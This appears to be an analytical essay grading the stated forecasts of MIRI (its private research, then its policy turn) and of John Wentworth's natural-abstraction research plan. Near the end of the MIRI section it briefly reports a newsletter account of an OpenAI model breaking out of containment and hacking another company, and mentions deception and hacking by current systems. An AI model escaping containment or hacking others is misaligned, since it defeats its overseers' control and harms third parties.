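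A year later, MIRI reported "limited progress" on the work that had most excited its leaders. Neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus.

### Verdicts on the expectations of 2017 to 2019

Several of the expectations were for something to happen "soon". In the verdicts below, "soon" always means within one year, which is fairly generous for a paper but rather strict for a research breakthrough.

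| When | Expectation | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Keep the exploratory work private at least until late 2017 | Met | MIRI kept the technical details private for much longer |
| April 2017 | Reconsider the programme's size and secrecy in the autumn | Cannot be judged | MIRI expanded the work but did not describe a review |
| April 2017 | Produce fewer new public results than in 2015 and 2016 | Met | MIRI later said that less of its new output was public |
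| December 2017 | Hire about ten research staff in two years, mostly software engineers | Partly met | Eight joined and a ninth was about to |
| November 2018 | Release no technical details "anytime soon" | Met | None appeared in the next year |
| November 2018 | The research will not "die soon" | Met | It was still MIRI's main focus a year later |
| November 2018 | Privacy will speed up the research overall | Cannot be judged | There is nothing to compare it with |
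| November 2018 | A paper on tiling agents will be out "soon" | Missed | MIRI did not list it among its main write-ups for 2019 |
| November 2018 | The next annual review will appear by the end of March 2019 | Missed | It appeared in May |
| December 2019 | More exciting results on core problems will come "reasonably soon" | Missed | Soares reported in 2020 that the project had largely failed |
| December 2019 | Hire about ten more research staff by the end of 2021 | Cannot be judged | MIRI changed direction and some staff left |
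| December 2019 | Run ten recruitment workshops in 2020, up from eight | Cannot be judged | MIRI moved most of its operations in March and gave no count in its 2020 update |

MIRI's forecasts about hiring and secrecy were fairly accurate, but MIRI largely controlled both. Its two missed forecasts about research are more informative. One was that Soares would soon publish a paper on the tiling problem, the problem of building a trusted successor. He said he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the problem while concentrating on the new directions. This was the only specific result he publicly connected with the project, so the paper would have given outsiders something to check. He promised it "soon", immediately added "or, at least, eventually", and said he no longer put much time into writing papers. The paper is not among the highlights in MIRI's 2020 update.

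The other missed forecast was about the project's central purpose. It predicted what the approach would produce, and Soares himself reported that the approach had largely failed. The forecast therefore counts as missed even though "reasonably soon" could have meant two or three years in a field this slow, which would put the deadline after the project had ended.

Whether the prediction that the research would not die soon came true depends more on how long "soon" is. MIRI made the prediction in November 2018 and had lost most of its hope in the research by December 2020. If "soon" covers two or three years, the prediction was missed, or at best partly met, since some people were still trying to rescue the work. But MIRI considered gaps of several years between results normal, so two years was not very long by its standards.

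### Why Soares gave up

Soares did not know why the project had failed. In MIRI's 2020 update, he suggested that MIRI might have carried it out badly, the domain might be inherently too difficult, or the underlying theory might be wrong.

If the theory was sound and MIRI executed it badly, another team could start from the same ideas and succeed. If the domain is just very difficult, a new team would run into the same obstacles, though it might get through them with enough time. If the theory was wrong, anyone who repeats the work will waste several years. Many people at MIRI, including Soares, still had some hope in the theory and thought that someone might rescue the projects by finding a mistake in their approach. This suggests that they leaned towards one of the first two explanations, although after years of work on the theory they were not the best judges of whether it was wrong.

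He could argue for stopping without settling the question, because he thought that alignment researchers had to find a solution before AGI arrived. If a project would need thirty years at its present pace and AGI is likely within fifteen, a riskier plan with some chance of working in ten years would be better. Rescuing the old project also takes time away from the search for such a plan.

The judgment that the research had "largely failed" depended partly on how soon AGI would arrive, since slow but real progress might have been a good reason to continue if there were no deadline. In 2017, MIRI had been very uncertain about timing and still saw a substantial chance of no AGI by 2035. If AGI is much further away than Soares feared, he may have stopped too early. But his 2018 post had already said that haste was essential, so the main change between the two posts was probably in how fast he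 thought the research was going.

After giving up on their favourite approach, MIRI's research leaders remained pessimistic about most other proposals for alignment and said that their next projects were unlikely to resemble anything popular elsewhere. They considered hosting several approaches at once, committing to a single new one, or carrying some of the old ideas forward in another form.

### What an outsider can conclude from a private failure

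Nobody outside MIRI can check the grade Soares gave this project. He might have been too generous in 2018 or too harsh in 2020, and the public posts would look the same.

MIRI's admission of failure is still better evidence than its earlier enthusiasm. MIRI depended on donations, and its posts from 2017 to 2019 had given donors reasons to support this work, so saying that it had largely failed could only make fundraising harder. MIRI held no formal fundraiser that winter and said it would make its case to donors once its plans were more solid. It had reasons to be open, since some of the staff were leaving and other people would soon have noticed, but it could have announced a change of direction without using the word "failed".

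The admission mainly shows that the two people who knew the project best no longer believed in it. It shows much less about what the project achieved, because their standard was extremely high. Gillen, for example, who worked on Kwa's team, told Bird Concept and colleagues that the team's project was a failure by the standard of actually solving any part of alignment, but that he had learned more in six months than at any other time in his life. The 2017 project may similarly have produced partial results that other researchers would have been glad to have, or it may have produced almost nothing.

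When MIRI announced its policy, Jack Clark, then policy director at OpenAI, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would generate data about the consequences. It has generated less data than he might have hoped, because most ambitious research fails, as the private project did, and there was no similar public project to compare it with. MIRI's public research in the same years is a poor comparison because different people worked on different problems.

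No technical account of the project seems to have appeared since. The original reasons for secrecy may still apply to some of it, particularly if Soares was right that the theory could be sound. But describing what the team tried and where it got stuck might have let other researchers work out which of his three explanations was correct. MIRI spent about $19 million from 2017 to 2020 and said the new directions had been its largest focus, but did not say what share of the money went to them.

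Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, may have been describing the same work in the comments on MIRI (2025), a fundraising post. A potential donor had asked for a list of past projects with their costs and results. Sabien, giving his own opinion, mentioned an ambitious research push in "2020/2021" that had involved many people and a speculative idea. He thought it had been "absolutely the right bet" but had produced essentially nothing. The dates fit the end of the 2017 project or an attempt to rescue it, though he could also have meant a successor. Sabien added that when MIRI's staff give projects a percentage chance of success, the projects seem to succeed about that often. MIRI published no percentage for the 2017 directions, so readers cannot test this claim on its largest research project of those years.

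### The research that continued

MIRI was not giving up on agent foundations, although some readers took the 2020 announcement to mean that it was. That research had continued alongside the private project, and MIRI published some of it but kept most of it private.

The public work that MIRI found most interesting in 2020 included Garrabrant's Cartesian frames and Vanessa Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for cases where none of the learner's hypotheses is exactly right. Cartesian frames describe agents without assuming a fixed boundary between the agent and its surroundings. Standard models begin with an agent that receives inputs and sends outputs through a stable channel. But someone who keeps all her appointments in a notebook could count as an agent using a notebook, or she and the notebook could together count as one agent. In Garrabrant's framework, such boundaries are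 choices about how to divide a situation, and the framework provides a way to study how those choices relate.

Some of the staff from the private project kept trying to rescue it, some turned to other experiments, and others left. MIRI promised to say more about its strategy as its plans became clearer, and by 2024 it had a new strategy centred on policy and public communication (MIRI, 2024).

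## MIRI's turn to policy and public communication from 2024

In December 2020, MIRI reported that its 2017 research directions had largely failed and promised more news about its strategy "as our plans solidify". In its next strategy update, published on 5 January 2024, MIRI announced that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. This was not among the options it had listed in 2020, which were all ways of doing alignment research.

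### Three years without a stated plan

MIRI published a lot in the meantime, mostly about how bad the situation was. In late 2021 Yudkowsky called it "incredibly grim" and wrote that he saw no way out through hard work alone. MIRI's researchers posted a series of dialogues with other people in the field, and in 2022 Yudkowsky published a long list of reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone. The closest MIRI came to a strategy post was his half-joking announcement, on April Fools' Day 2022, that its new strategy was to help humanity die with dignity. The newsletter stopped that July and did not return until *April 2024 Newsletter* (Stewart, 2024), which covered what readers had missed.

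In the January 2024 update, MIRI described 2021 and 2022 as a search for better plans, alongside some continued support for its older research programmes. It spent about $12 million in those two years. The change of direction came in 2023. That March, Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite worldwide ban on large new training runs. The article made MIRI's direction clear, but MIRI's official description of itself was slower to change. As late as 29 November, Bourgon (2023), in his *Written statement* to a US Senate forum, described MIRI's focus as studying the technical challenges of making smarter-than-human AI safe.

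MIRI kept its promise, since it had said only that news would follow once the plans were solid, and by its own account that happened in 2023. However, the promise was very hard to break because it had no date. The formal fundraiser that MIRI put off in 2020 did not take place until December 2025.

### The January 2024 update

Malo Bourgon wrote the update. He had recently taken over from Soares as chief executive, a change MIRI had announced in October. He argued that AI smarter than people could be only a few years away, that researchers knew far too little about how to align it, and that most of the field's work avoided the hardest parts of the problem. He concluded that researchers were very unlikely to finish in time, and that the only remaining hope was to get more time, which governments could provide by stopping development.

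MIRI had believed most of this for years without concluding that it should work on policy, because it considered an enforceable international agreement even less likely than a technical solution. It changed its mind because it lost more hope in alignment research and because the public response in 2023 was better than it had expected. Yudkowsky's article was the most viewed page on *TIME*'s website for a week. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. When Bourgon attended the Senate forum, Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, opened it by asking everyone for their probability of doomsday.

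MIRI set itself three objectives:

- **Policy:** make it more likely that the major governments agree to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI until people understand it far better and can keep it out of dangerous hands. If they won't agree yet, the next best thing is an "off switch", meaning the legal and technical ability to halt development later.
- **Communications:** explain the danger candidly to a broad audience, mainly to support the policy goal.
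- **Research:** continue some technical alignment research, and add research that supports the other two objectives.

Bourgon wrote that policy efforts "seem very unlikely to save us", but that every other plan MIRI knew of seemed even less likely to work. He gave no probability. His argument doesn't depend on one, because policy only has to be the best of several bad options, but without one, no outcome could show that his estimate was badly off.

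Both halves of that comparison are open to doubt. One commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, and pointed out that conceptual progress is often invisible until it suddenly arrives. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether before Einstein showed they didn't need it. On this view, a few years of slow progress are weak evidence about the next ten. Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, recorded her own doubts about the policy half in a footnote. She thought research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and she expected more from persuading decision-makers at AI companies than from hoping for substantial regulation within one to three years. Almost three years later, there is no international halt, so her caution about regulation looks justified so far.

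### What MIRI planned and what it delivered

In May 2024 MIRI published a separate communications strategy under the heading "Shut it Down". It distinguished "rock" content, such as books and websites that stay useful for years, from "wave" content, such as interviews and social media posts that respond to the news. MIRI wanted to start with rock content and named three projects it was exploring: a new website for newcomers, a short book for general readers, and a detailed online reference for the complications the book would have to leave out.

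All three now exist, though the website was late. In *MIRI Communications Team 2024 Recap*, Howe blamed the delay mainly on the difficulty of writing for people less technical than MIRI's usual readers, but also on trouble with web developers and changes of strategy. Some of the team were also disappointed by how little they had published that year. When a forum user called Roko asked what MIRI was doing, a team member answered that changing direction had taken up much of 2024.

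Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, came out in September 2025. It argues that everyone on Earth will die if anyone builds superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) with anything like current methods. In its report on 2025, MIRI said the book had reached number 7 on the *New York Times* nonfiction list and that interviews with Yudkowsky and Soares had received millions of views. Before publication, the two had said they would never make any money from the book unless it dramatically exceeded their expectations. Producing and promoting it has cost far more than it has earned, so by that standard the book, though successful, did not dramatically exceed their expectations.

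The verdicts below cover the plans that someone can check.

| When | Plan or forecast | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | Report on the new strategy as plans solidify | Met | The update came in January 2024 |
| January 2024 | Continue alignment research and expand the research team | Partly met | MIRI started a governance team, but alignment research shrank |
| April 2024 | Expand the governance team from 2 people to 5–8 by the end of the year | Cannot be judged | MIRI's end-of-year update gave no head count |
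| April–May 2024 | Raise funds in 2024, possibly with a formal year-end fundraiser | Cannot be judged | MIRI dropped the fundraiser because its reserves had held up |
| 2024 | Launch a new website that year | Missed | It launched early in 2025 |
| May 2024 | A short book for general readers | Met | Published in September 2025 |
| May 2024 | A detailed online reference | Met | Published with the book |
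| December 2024 | Spend $6.5M–7M in 2025 | Missed, narrowly | About $7.1M |
| December 2025 | Raise $6M by 31 December | Partly met | $3.4M, including $1.6M in matching funds |
| December 2025 | Spend about $8M in 2026 | Not yet due | |
| December 2025 | Enlarge the communications team in 2026 | Not yet due | |

The 2025 spending forecast was the fifth that MIRI gave as a range, and the fourth to miss. With this miss, the chance of so few hits falls to below 1% if MIRI meant each range to have an 80% chance of being right, and to about 19% if it meant 50%. Three of the four misses were overspends, so a donor would be wise to treat the top of MIRI's range as its best guess.

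Hiring went more slowly than the new strategy suggested. The communications team grew from two people to about six in 2024. In its end-of-year update, MIRI (2024) said it was eager to add a few more in 2025, along with more governance researchers. A year later it counted roughly seven communications staff, but this time the figure included Yudkowsky and Soares, so the team had probably not grown.

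MIRI continued technical alignment research, but by December 2025 it described what remained as "a small amount". This decline was consistent with its January 2024 expectation that the work would become a lower priority. MIRI had also promised to expand the research team, which on its own might have suggested a different outcome.

MIRI had said it did not know whether donors would fund its new strategy, and the fundraiser tested this. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) reports about 350 donors. The 155 who had given before supplied 62% of the money. Early in 2026, an anonymous donor added $2.9 million and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave $10 million. Together, these gifts and the fundraiser roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, so a lack of money is unlikely to be the reason if MIRI misses its hiring goals for 2026.

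For 2026, MIRI also planned to produce less new content, help other people use what it already had, and respond more to the news. By June it had instead launched a new publication. MIRI's *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) describes daily news and commentary on AI in general, including jobs and privacy. This fits the plan to respond to the news, but it is a lot of new content. The governance team had six papers accepted for a workshop at a machine learning conference. The team had also planned to move from broad questions to proposals that a politician could use immediately. Recent posts on the MIRI Technical Governance Team's *MIRI TGT Blog* include an introduction to checking how others use AI chips and advice for new researchers, neither of which is close to a draft bill.

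MIRI also changed its position on protests. In 2024 it listed them among the things it would not do, saying they did not play to its strengths. In 2026 it was asking readers to pledge to march in Washington if 100,000 others pledged too. Under the rule about changed plans, this counts neither for nor against MIRI's forecasts, though it shows how quickly MIRI's view of its own strengths could change.

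### A goal that depends on governments

MIRI could complete a book or a website by working hard, but the goal of this work is an international halt, which MIRI cannot bring about by itself. Its old research goals didn't depend on anyone else's consent, and anyone with the training could check a proof like logical induction once it existed. MIRI could now do everything on its list without a halt following. A halt might also follow a disaster that would have frightened governments even if MIRI had written nothing.

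The governance team has at least described the goal in enough detail that people would recognize it if it were reached. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) compares four ways the world might handle advanced AI and finds an unacceptable risk of catastrophe in all but one, in which countries build an off switch and then halt development. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, sets out a draft agreement that would stop dangerous advances but let people keep using today's safe AI applications. Readers could compare a future treaty with this draft clause by clause.

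No such treaty exists, but the subject has moved closer to ordinary politics. In April 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the threat, where he said that the Senate had not seriously discussed it. In June, Anthropic said it would be good for the world to have the option to slow or pause frontier development. The Future of Life Institute's *The most urgent warning shot yet* reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked for the tools to slow down. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reported that an engineer, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic in September and accused AI companies of racing to superintelligence. That month the US and China began a dialogue on AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter*, and in October six companies signed an accord with the White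 House.

It is very hard to say how much of this is due to MIRI. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI is reporting private remarks from people who had reason to be polite. The same newsletter that covered the employees' appeal also reported that an OpenAI model had broken out of containment and hacked another company, which probably worried people more than the book did. MIRI wrote in December 2025 that it was too early to assess the book's effect with confidence.

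### Whether the change was an honest update

There is a good case that MIRI's change of plan was an honest update. MIRI said publicly that its main project had failed, explained which events of 2023 had changed its mind, and published a senior colleague's disagreement. It could have kept asking the same donors to fund the same kind of research, and it admitted that it did not know how many of them would support the new work. The page where MIRI introduces itself on its website now says that its efforts "failed to prevent the current emergency", which few nonprofits would say there. Given what MIRI believed about alignment research, refusing to change plans would also have been a poor sign.

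The objection is that each change of plan also starts a new track record. By its own account, MIRI set out in 2000 to speed up AI, then turned to alignment around 2003, to building a community around 2006, to agent foundations in 2013, to its private research in 2017 and to policy in 2023. It has therefore changed its main strategy about every four or five years, and that is often too little time for a long-term strategy to succeed or clearly fail. The new work also has no equivalent of the yearly forecasts that Soares and Garrabrant published and graded. MIRI could make such forecasts about policy, for example by estimating how many members of Congress will publicly support a halt by the end of next year.

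Some of the vagueness is deliberate. In the comments on MIRI's 2025 fundraising post, Duncan Sabien told the potential donor who had asked for a list of outputs and budgets that MIRI wants the freedom to try unusual things without justifying each one exhaustively, and that donors who want a specific, known product should give it less money. When the donor asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI could tell, he named the book and the earlier agent foundations research as clear successes. The answer is candid and the approach is a reasonable way to run experiments, but donors have to rely on MIRI's own assessment of its work.

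Matthew Barnett, a critic of MIRI's views, complained more broadly in the comments on MIRI's communications strategy. He said its researchers rarely predict anything new before the catastrophe itself, so nobody can test their theory in time. A common reply is that you can be sure a strong chess program will beat you without predicting any of its moves. Another commenter answered that an astronomer who expects an asteroid to hit the Earth can normally say where it will be next month. The chess example works because thousands of games have already shown who wins, and there is no such record for superintelligence. Sabien thinks deception and hacking by current systems confirm what MIRI had long said. They may well, but it is hard to give MIRI much credit for forecasts without dates or probabilities.

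The 2024 update makes one forecast that events could refute, that alignment research will almost certainly not succeed in time. One commenter, who had argued with MIRI about its strategy as early as 2011, thought it had been overconfident then about solving alignment quickly and was probably overconfident now about how hard it is. Another argued that if MIRI is wrong about this, people should trust it less on other subjects too. If companies build superintelligence without a halt and it goes well, MIRI will have been wrong about the main reason for its new strategy.

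## John Wentworth's "The Plan", 2021 to 2025

John Wentworth works mostly on agent foundations, in recent years with one collaborator, David Lorell. At the end of each year from 2021 to 2025, he posted a plan for solving the alignment problem, titled "The Plan", and from 2022 he also reported on its progress. He put dates or probabilities on several forecasts and later revisited many of them, so they are easier to score than the hopes for MIRI's private research, although he too was grading his own work.

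### Reading an AI's concepts and changing its goal

The plan starts with understanding abstraction well enough to read an AI's internal concepts. An abstraction is a summary that leaves out nearly all the detail, as the concept "tree" leaves out the position of every leaf. Researchers would then look through the AI's concepts for a good goal and make the AI pursue it, which Wentworth calls retargeting the search.

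Retargeting assumes that a capable AI contains a general procedure for finding ways to reach a goal, and that this procedure is separate from the goal. A car's navigation system works this way, because changing the destination doesn't require changing the software that finds the route. If an AI's goal is stored as a similar entry, and researchers can read the language it is written in, they could replace the goal with a better one.

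In 2021 Wentworth had human values themselves in mind as the goal for alignment. By late 2022 he was open to other goals, such as corrigibility (accepting correction), and thought researchers would have to find out which goals an AI's own concepts could express. A conversation with Yudkowsky had helped change his mind. If people want an AI that accepts correction, a mathematical description of human values has to describe corrigibility as well.

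He has spent most of his effort on abstraction. Wentworth (2021) described the tool he wanted as a "thermometer of abstraction", which would take a neural network or a simulation and report the abstractions in it in a standard form. Researchers could then measure whether a network has a concept of a tree, much as thermometers let physicists measure heat instead of arguing about it. After abstraction, he planned to work on selection theorems, which are proofs about the internal structures that evolution or training tends to produce. One such theorem might explain why both organisms and trained networks end up with semi-independent parts. He expected selection theorems to accomplish most of what remained in the plan.

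### Natural abstraction and natural latents

All of this depends on AIs having concepts that people can recognize. LessWrong's *Natural Abstraction* gives the hypothesis that only a little information about most physical systems matters far away from them, and that many different kinds of mind will learn to use roughly that information as their concepts.

Some everyday evidence for this is that babies learn a word from a handful of examples, so they must already have a good idea of which things are worth naming. But different models can make the same predictions while using completely different internal quantities, and a translation between them might not exist. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) derives conditions under which one must exist.

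A latent is a quantity that a model uses to explain observations without observing it directly, such as the bias of a coin. Suppose that two minds observe the same two parts of the world, X₁ and X₂. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions. Mediation means that the parts are independent once you know the latent:

P[X₁, X₂ | Λ] = P[X₁ | Λ] · P[X₂ | Λ]

Redundancy means that you can work out the latent from either part alone, so there are functions f₁ and f₂ for which

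Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

For example, suppose two newspapers print the same winning lottery number every day, each next to a different crossword. The lottery number is a natural latent. It is redundant, because you can read it in either paper, and it mediates, because once you know it, you can learn nothing more about one paper from the other. The last digit is redundant but doesn't mediate, because the papers also agree on the other digits. The whole of the first newspaper mediates but isn't redundant, because nobody can reconstruct its crossword from the second.

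Suppose Alice thinks in terms of the lottery number and Bob uses some other latent. Alice knows only that Bob's latent fully explains the connection between the papers. It must therefore contain the lottery number in some form, because if it left out a digit, it wouldn't explain why the papers agree on that digit. So Alice's concept is always a function of Bob's, whatever else he keeps track of.

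Wentworth and Lorell also proved the converse, that only natural latents have this guarantee. Bob might use the whole first newspaper as his latent, or the whole second one. Alice can be sure of a translation in both cases only if she can work out her latent from either newspaper alone, which is the redundancy condition.

Real systems meet these conditions only approximately. The standard example is a gas in a box. Every collision magnifies any uncertainty about the molecules' motion, so after a short time nearly everything an observer knew about individual molecules is useless for prediction. Only the total energy, the number of molecules and the volume still help. You can measure nearly the same temperature in any small region, and once you know it, the details of one region are almost no help in predicting a distant one. Temperature is therefore an approximate natural latent. An alien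 or an AI that predicted the gas equally well, and could explain why distant regions resemble each other, would have temperature somewhere in its model.

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the bound on the approximation error with a coin whose bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times, notes which side came up more often, and then flips it another 1,000 times. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches. The winning side of the first batch is nearly redundant, since the second batch almost always gives the same answer, and the remaining uncertainty averages 0.058 bits. The theorem limits the total error to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, so someone who knows the bias has at most 0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the winning side. A rough check supports the 0.058 figure, since the answer is in real doubt only if the bias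 is within about 0.03 of one half, which happens about 6% of the time, and a toss-up has one bit of uncertainty.

The guarantee has limits that matter for the plan. Many systems have no interesting natural latent. The guarantee also requires both minds to make the same predictions. In June 2024, Wentworth and Lorell found that nearly the same predictions aren't enough, because a tiny difference in predictions can go with a much larger difference in latents. Researchers would also still have to work out where in a network to look for the translation, because the proof only shows that one exists.

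### What he predicted in 2021

Wentworth gave the plan "better than a 50/50 chance" of working before AGI arrived. He hoped and expected to have efficient algorithms for extracting abstractions "demo-ready in the first half of next year", after which engineers would apply them to interpretability while he moved on to other things.

Wentworth's other forecast was about the whole field. In 2021, he thought alignment researchers did not know which questions to ask or which tools to use. He expected them to have "a general roadmap and toolset", or a paradigm, within about five years, and he called this a crucial part of his reasoning. At the very least, he expected to have a workable paradigm himself, whether or not anyone else adopted it. He based the five-year estimate on the rate of progress at the time and a gut feeling about how close the right ideas were.

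Wentworth himself raised the objection that MIRI had worked on the foundations of agency for years and made slow progress. He answered that MIRI had asked narrower questions. It treated tiling, the problem of agents that build trusted successors, as a problem about proof systems verifying other proof systems. Wentworth wanted to treat it as a simple model of evolution. He planned to start with things that copy themselves, then let the copies vary, and check the theory against real organisms. He expected the more general theory to be easier to find, because biology, economics and machine learning could all supply data.

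This was a reasonable answer, but in giving it Wentworth discarded the best outside view he had. MIRI had produced one important theorem within a few years, and it led to no practical method. So far Wentworth's project has had much the same result.

### 2022: late algorithms and good spirits

By December 2022 the algorithms were five months overdue. Wentworth (2022) wrote that this goal "basically didn't happen". He and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to compute natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules, with almost no success. He had more success looking for a more local kind of abstraction in a network that generates images. But he had mostly spent the time on other things, such as training new researchers, writing introductory posts, and saying yes to nearly every conference and workshop in the first half of the year, which he now regretted.

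Wentworth was still cheerful. He revealed that a year earlier he had privately expected the plan to take about 8 years, about 3 for the core concepts of agent foundations and 5 for getting a mathematical theory to give useful results on real systems, which he called crossing the theory-practice gap. The two would overlap, with somewhat more of the theory early on. This was his inside view, and his public estimate of "better than 50/50" allowed for things going worse than his gut expected. One year in, he thought he was on the 8-year pace or slightly ahead. Theory had gone "considerably faster than expected" and practice "mildly slower".

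He also thought the field's paradigm was becoming clear. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, and MIRI's Scott Garrabrant had both arrived at roughly the problem he was working on, and interpretability researchers seemed to be approaching it experimentally. He gave a 40% chance that the field would converge on "decoding the internal language of neural nets" as its main work within one to two years. He expected interpretability researchers to accept fairly quickly that they also needed a mathematical account of the things in the world that a network represents.

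### 2023 and 2024: natural latents and the image editor

The next year, Wentworth (2023) described natural latents, which improved on his earlier mathematics in three ways. They no longer required infinitely large systems, they allowed for approximation, and they worked with any probabilistic model. He now hoped for a "grand theorem" proving that certain structures inside a trained system tend to line up with natural abstractions in its surroundings. Interpretability researchers could use the theorem to work out which parts of a network to read and what those parts represent. He made no dated forecast that year. He and Lorell had been experimenting with an image-generating network for a couple of months, and if that succeeded they would probably turn it into a simple product.

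They aimed to build an image editor. Existing tools could already change an image by altering numbers inside a neural network, but the changes often didn't match anything a person would think of as one thing. If natural latents corresponded to human concepts, a user could move one person's head without changing the rest of the picture. They tried to "speedrun" the theory-practice gap by choosing the easiest and crudest option at every step. They thought this probably wouldn't work, but expected to learn something.

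After three to four months the project was not working very well, and they had learned little. Wentworth (2024) called it "a pretty major mistake". They then spent several weeks applying natural latents to fluid mechanics. They hoped to build a simulator that would automatically identify which large-scale quantities to track, which currently takes a human expert. This work had produced nothing notable by the end of the year. Between the two projects they proved a number of smaller theoretical results, and by December they had started another project with an image generator.

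Wentworth had "largely given up" hope that the field would soon find a paradigm, and he put the probability of a good outcome at "definitely below 50%". He and Lorell now assumed that they would have to do more of the work themselves. They estimated they would need to be three to four times as productive to feel basically on track. Wentworth thought this was plausible because he believed working with Lorell had already made him more productive by a similar factor.

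In 2021 Wentworth gave the odds of the plan working in time, while in 2024 he gave the odds of a good outcome by any route, which he put below one half. If a successful plan means a good outcome, the plan can't be more likely than a good outcome. His odds for the plan must therefore have dropped below one half too.

### 2025 and 2026: the next foothold and a broken proof

Wentworth (2025) described natural latents as a foothold on the problem of abstraction, arguably the only rigorous one so far. He wrote that the main task was now to find the next one, a search he called "wide open, very exploratory". By his account, natural latents help to identify which quantities matter, but explain little about the laws that connect them, such as the gas laws. They also don't explain how a mind should represent those quantities, or why engineers in so many fields draw their systems as boxes joined by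 wires. The part of the programme that he had once called selection theorems, about how patterns get into a network during training, was even less understood.

Much of 2025 had gone into Wentworth and Lorell's conjecture that wherever an approximate stochastic natural latent exists, a comparably good deterministic one does too. You can compute a deterministic latent from either part. The stochastic kind is looser, requiring only that once you have seen one part, the other gives no further information about the latent. Stochastic latents are easier to look for in data, but the translation theorem in the 2025 paper is about deterministic ones. In April, Wentworth and Lorell offered a $500 bounty for a proof of the conjecture.

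In August they announced a proof in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, where ∃ means "there exists", after spending most of four months on the problem. They expected the result to be "foundational for basically all of our work on natural latents going forward". One step of the proof turned out to be invalid, and they could not repair it. In October Alfred Harwood and Jeremy Gillen showed that another theorem Wentworth and Lorell had published that summer was false. Lorell (2025) proved a substitute that uses a different measure of error.

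The conjecture itself still looked true. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports a numerical search in which the best deterministic latent never had more than about 1.82 times the total error of the best stochastic one. In August 2026, a year after the first attempt, Wentworth and Lorell published a new proof.

In his December 2025 update, Wentworth did not mention the failed proof, though it had taken up about a third of the year. The translation theorem doesn't depend on that proof. But four months after calling the result foundational, he had moved his main focus away from natural latents.

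Wentworth had not posted a plan for 2026 by 5 December, which means little because his last three all came out between 29 and 31 December. The project now has a third person, Gretta Duleba, who used to run MIRI's communications team. She began working on natural abstraction full time in January, starting by writing down ideas that Wentworth had never properly explained. In *Modeling Concepts Probabilistically*, Duleba (2026) writes that nobody knows much about how minds store many overlapping concepts at once. An orange, for instance, might be a kind of ball or a kind of fruit. Not knowing this makes it much harder to find latents inside real networks.

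### The verdicts

| When | Forecast | Due | Verdict | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | The plan works before AGI (better than 50%) | When AGI arrives | Not yet due | By 2024 he put a good outcome below 50% |
| 2021 | Efficient abstraction algorithms ready to demonstrate | June 2022 | Missed | "Basically didn't happen" |
| 2021 | Engineers apply the algorithms to interpretability | No date | Cannot be judged | They had no finished algorithms to apply |
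| 2021 | A paradigm for the field, or at least for himself, in about 5 years | End of 2026 | Not yet due | He had largely given up on the field's by 2024 |
| 2022 | Core theory takes about 3 years | About the end of 2024 | Missed | A year later he was looking for the next foothold |
| 2022 | The whole plan takes about 8 years | End of 2029 | Not yet due | |
| 2022 | The field converges on decoding networks' internal language (40%) | December 2024 | Missed | He reported no such convergence |
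| 2023 | A simple product, if the image work succeeds | No date | Cannot be judged | The image work did not succeed |
| 2024 | A further 3–4x gain in productivity is "very plausible" | No date | Cannot be judged | He gave no figure in 2025 |

"Missed" is a little harsh for the 40% forecast, because Wentworth gave a 60% chance that the field would not converge. His Brier score on it is 0.4² = 0.16, better than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%. The five-year paradigm forecast has a few weeks left, but nothing suggests that the field is about to agree on a roadmap. A year ago, Wentworth's own roadmap was still missing central parts.

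Wentworth's estimate of three years for core theory is the hardest of his estimates to match to calendar dates, because he first published it in December 2022, a year into the period, and said that theory and application would overlap. On a generous reading, he meant three years of theoretical work, which could have ended after December 2024. He spent part of 2022, most of 2023, well over half of 2024 and apparently nearly all of 2025 on theory. That adds up to roughly three years, after which the core was still incomplete.

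The next table sets the 8-year estimate beside the state of the work each December.

| December | Years left | State of the work |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | No working algorithms, and the mathematics copes badly with approximation |
| 2023 | 6 | Natural latents fix that, and work on an image network has begun |
| 2024 | 5 | The image editor has failed, and the pair want to be 3–4 times as productive |
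| 2025 | 4 | They do not know what the next piece of core theory is |
| 2026 | 3 | They have proved their conjecture about natural latents |

The productivity figure gives a rough idea of how far behind they were. If "on track" meant finishing by the end of 2029, they had five years of work left at the required pace, or 15 to 20 years at their actual pace, which would mean finishing between 2039 and 2044. Wentworth didn't define "on track", and he may have meant finishing before AGI, which he thought might be about ten years off. In that case, the remaining work would take 30 to 40 years at their actual pace.

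### Theory, application and other people

Wentworth was fairly good at predicting that he would get theoretical results. In 2024 he wrote that they went far beyond what he would have expected in 2020 from himself and one other person. He was worse at judging how complete the theory was. In 2022 he was pleased to have a satisfying proof about the form natural abstractions take, and planned to write it up as a paper. Two years later he wrote that the one big problem with that period's mathematics was that it didn't handle approximation well. Nothing in a real network satisfies a condition exactly, so the theory that was going "considerably faster than expected" could not have been applied to one as it stood. *Natural Abstractions* (2023), by Chan, Lang and Jenner, had already criticized the agenda's progress.

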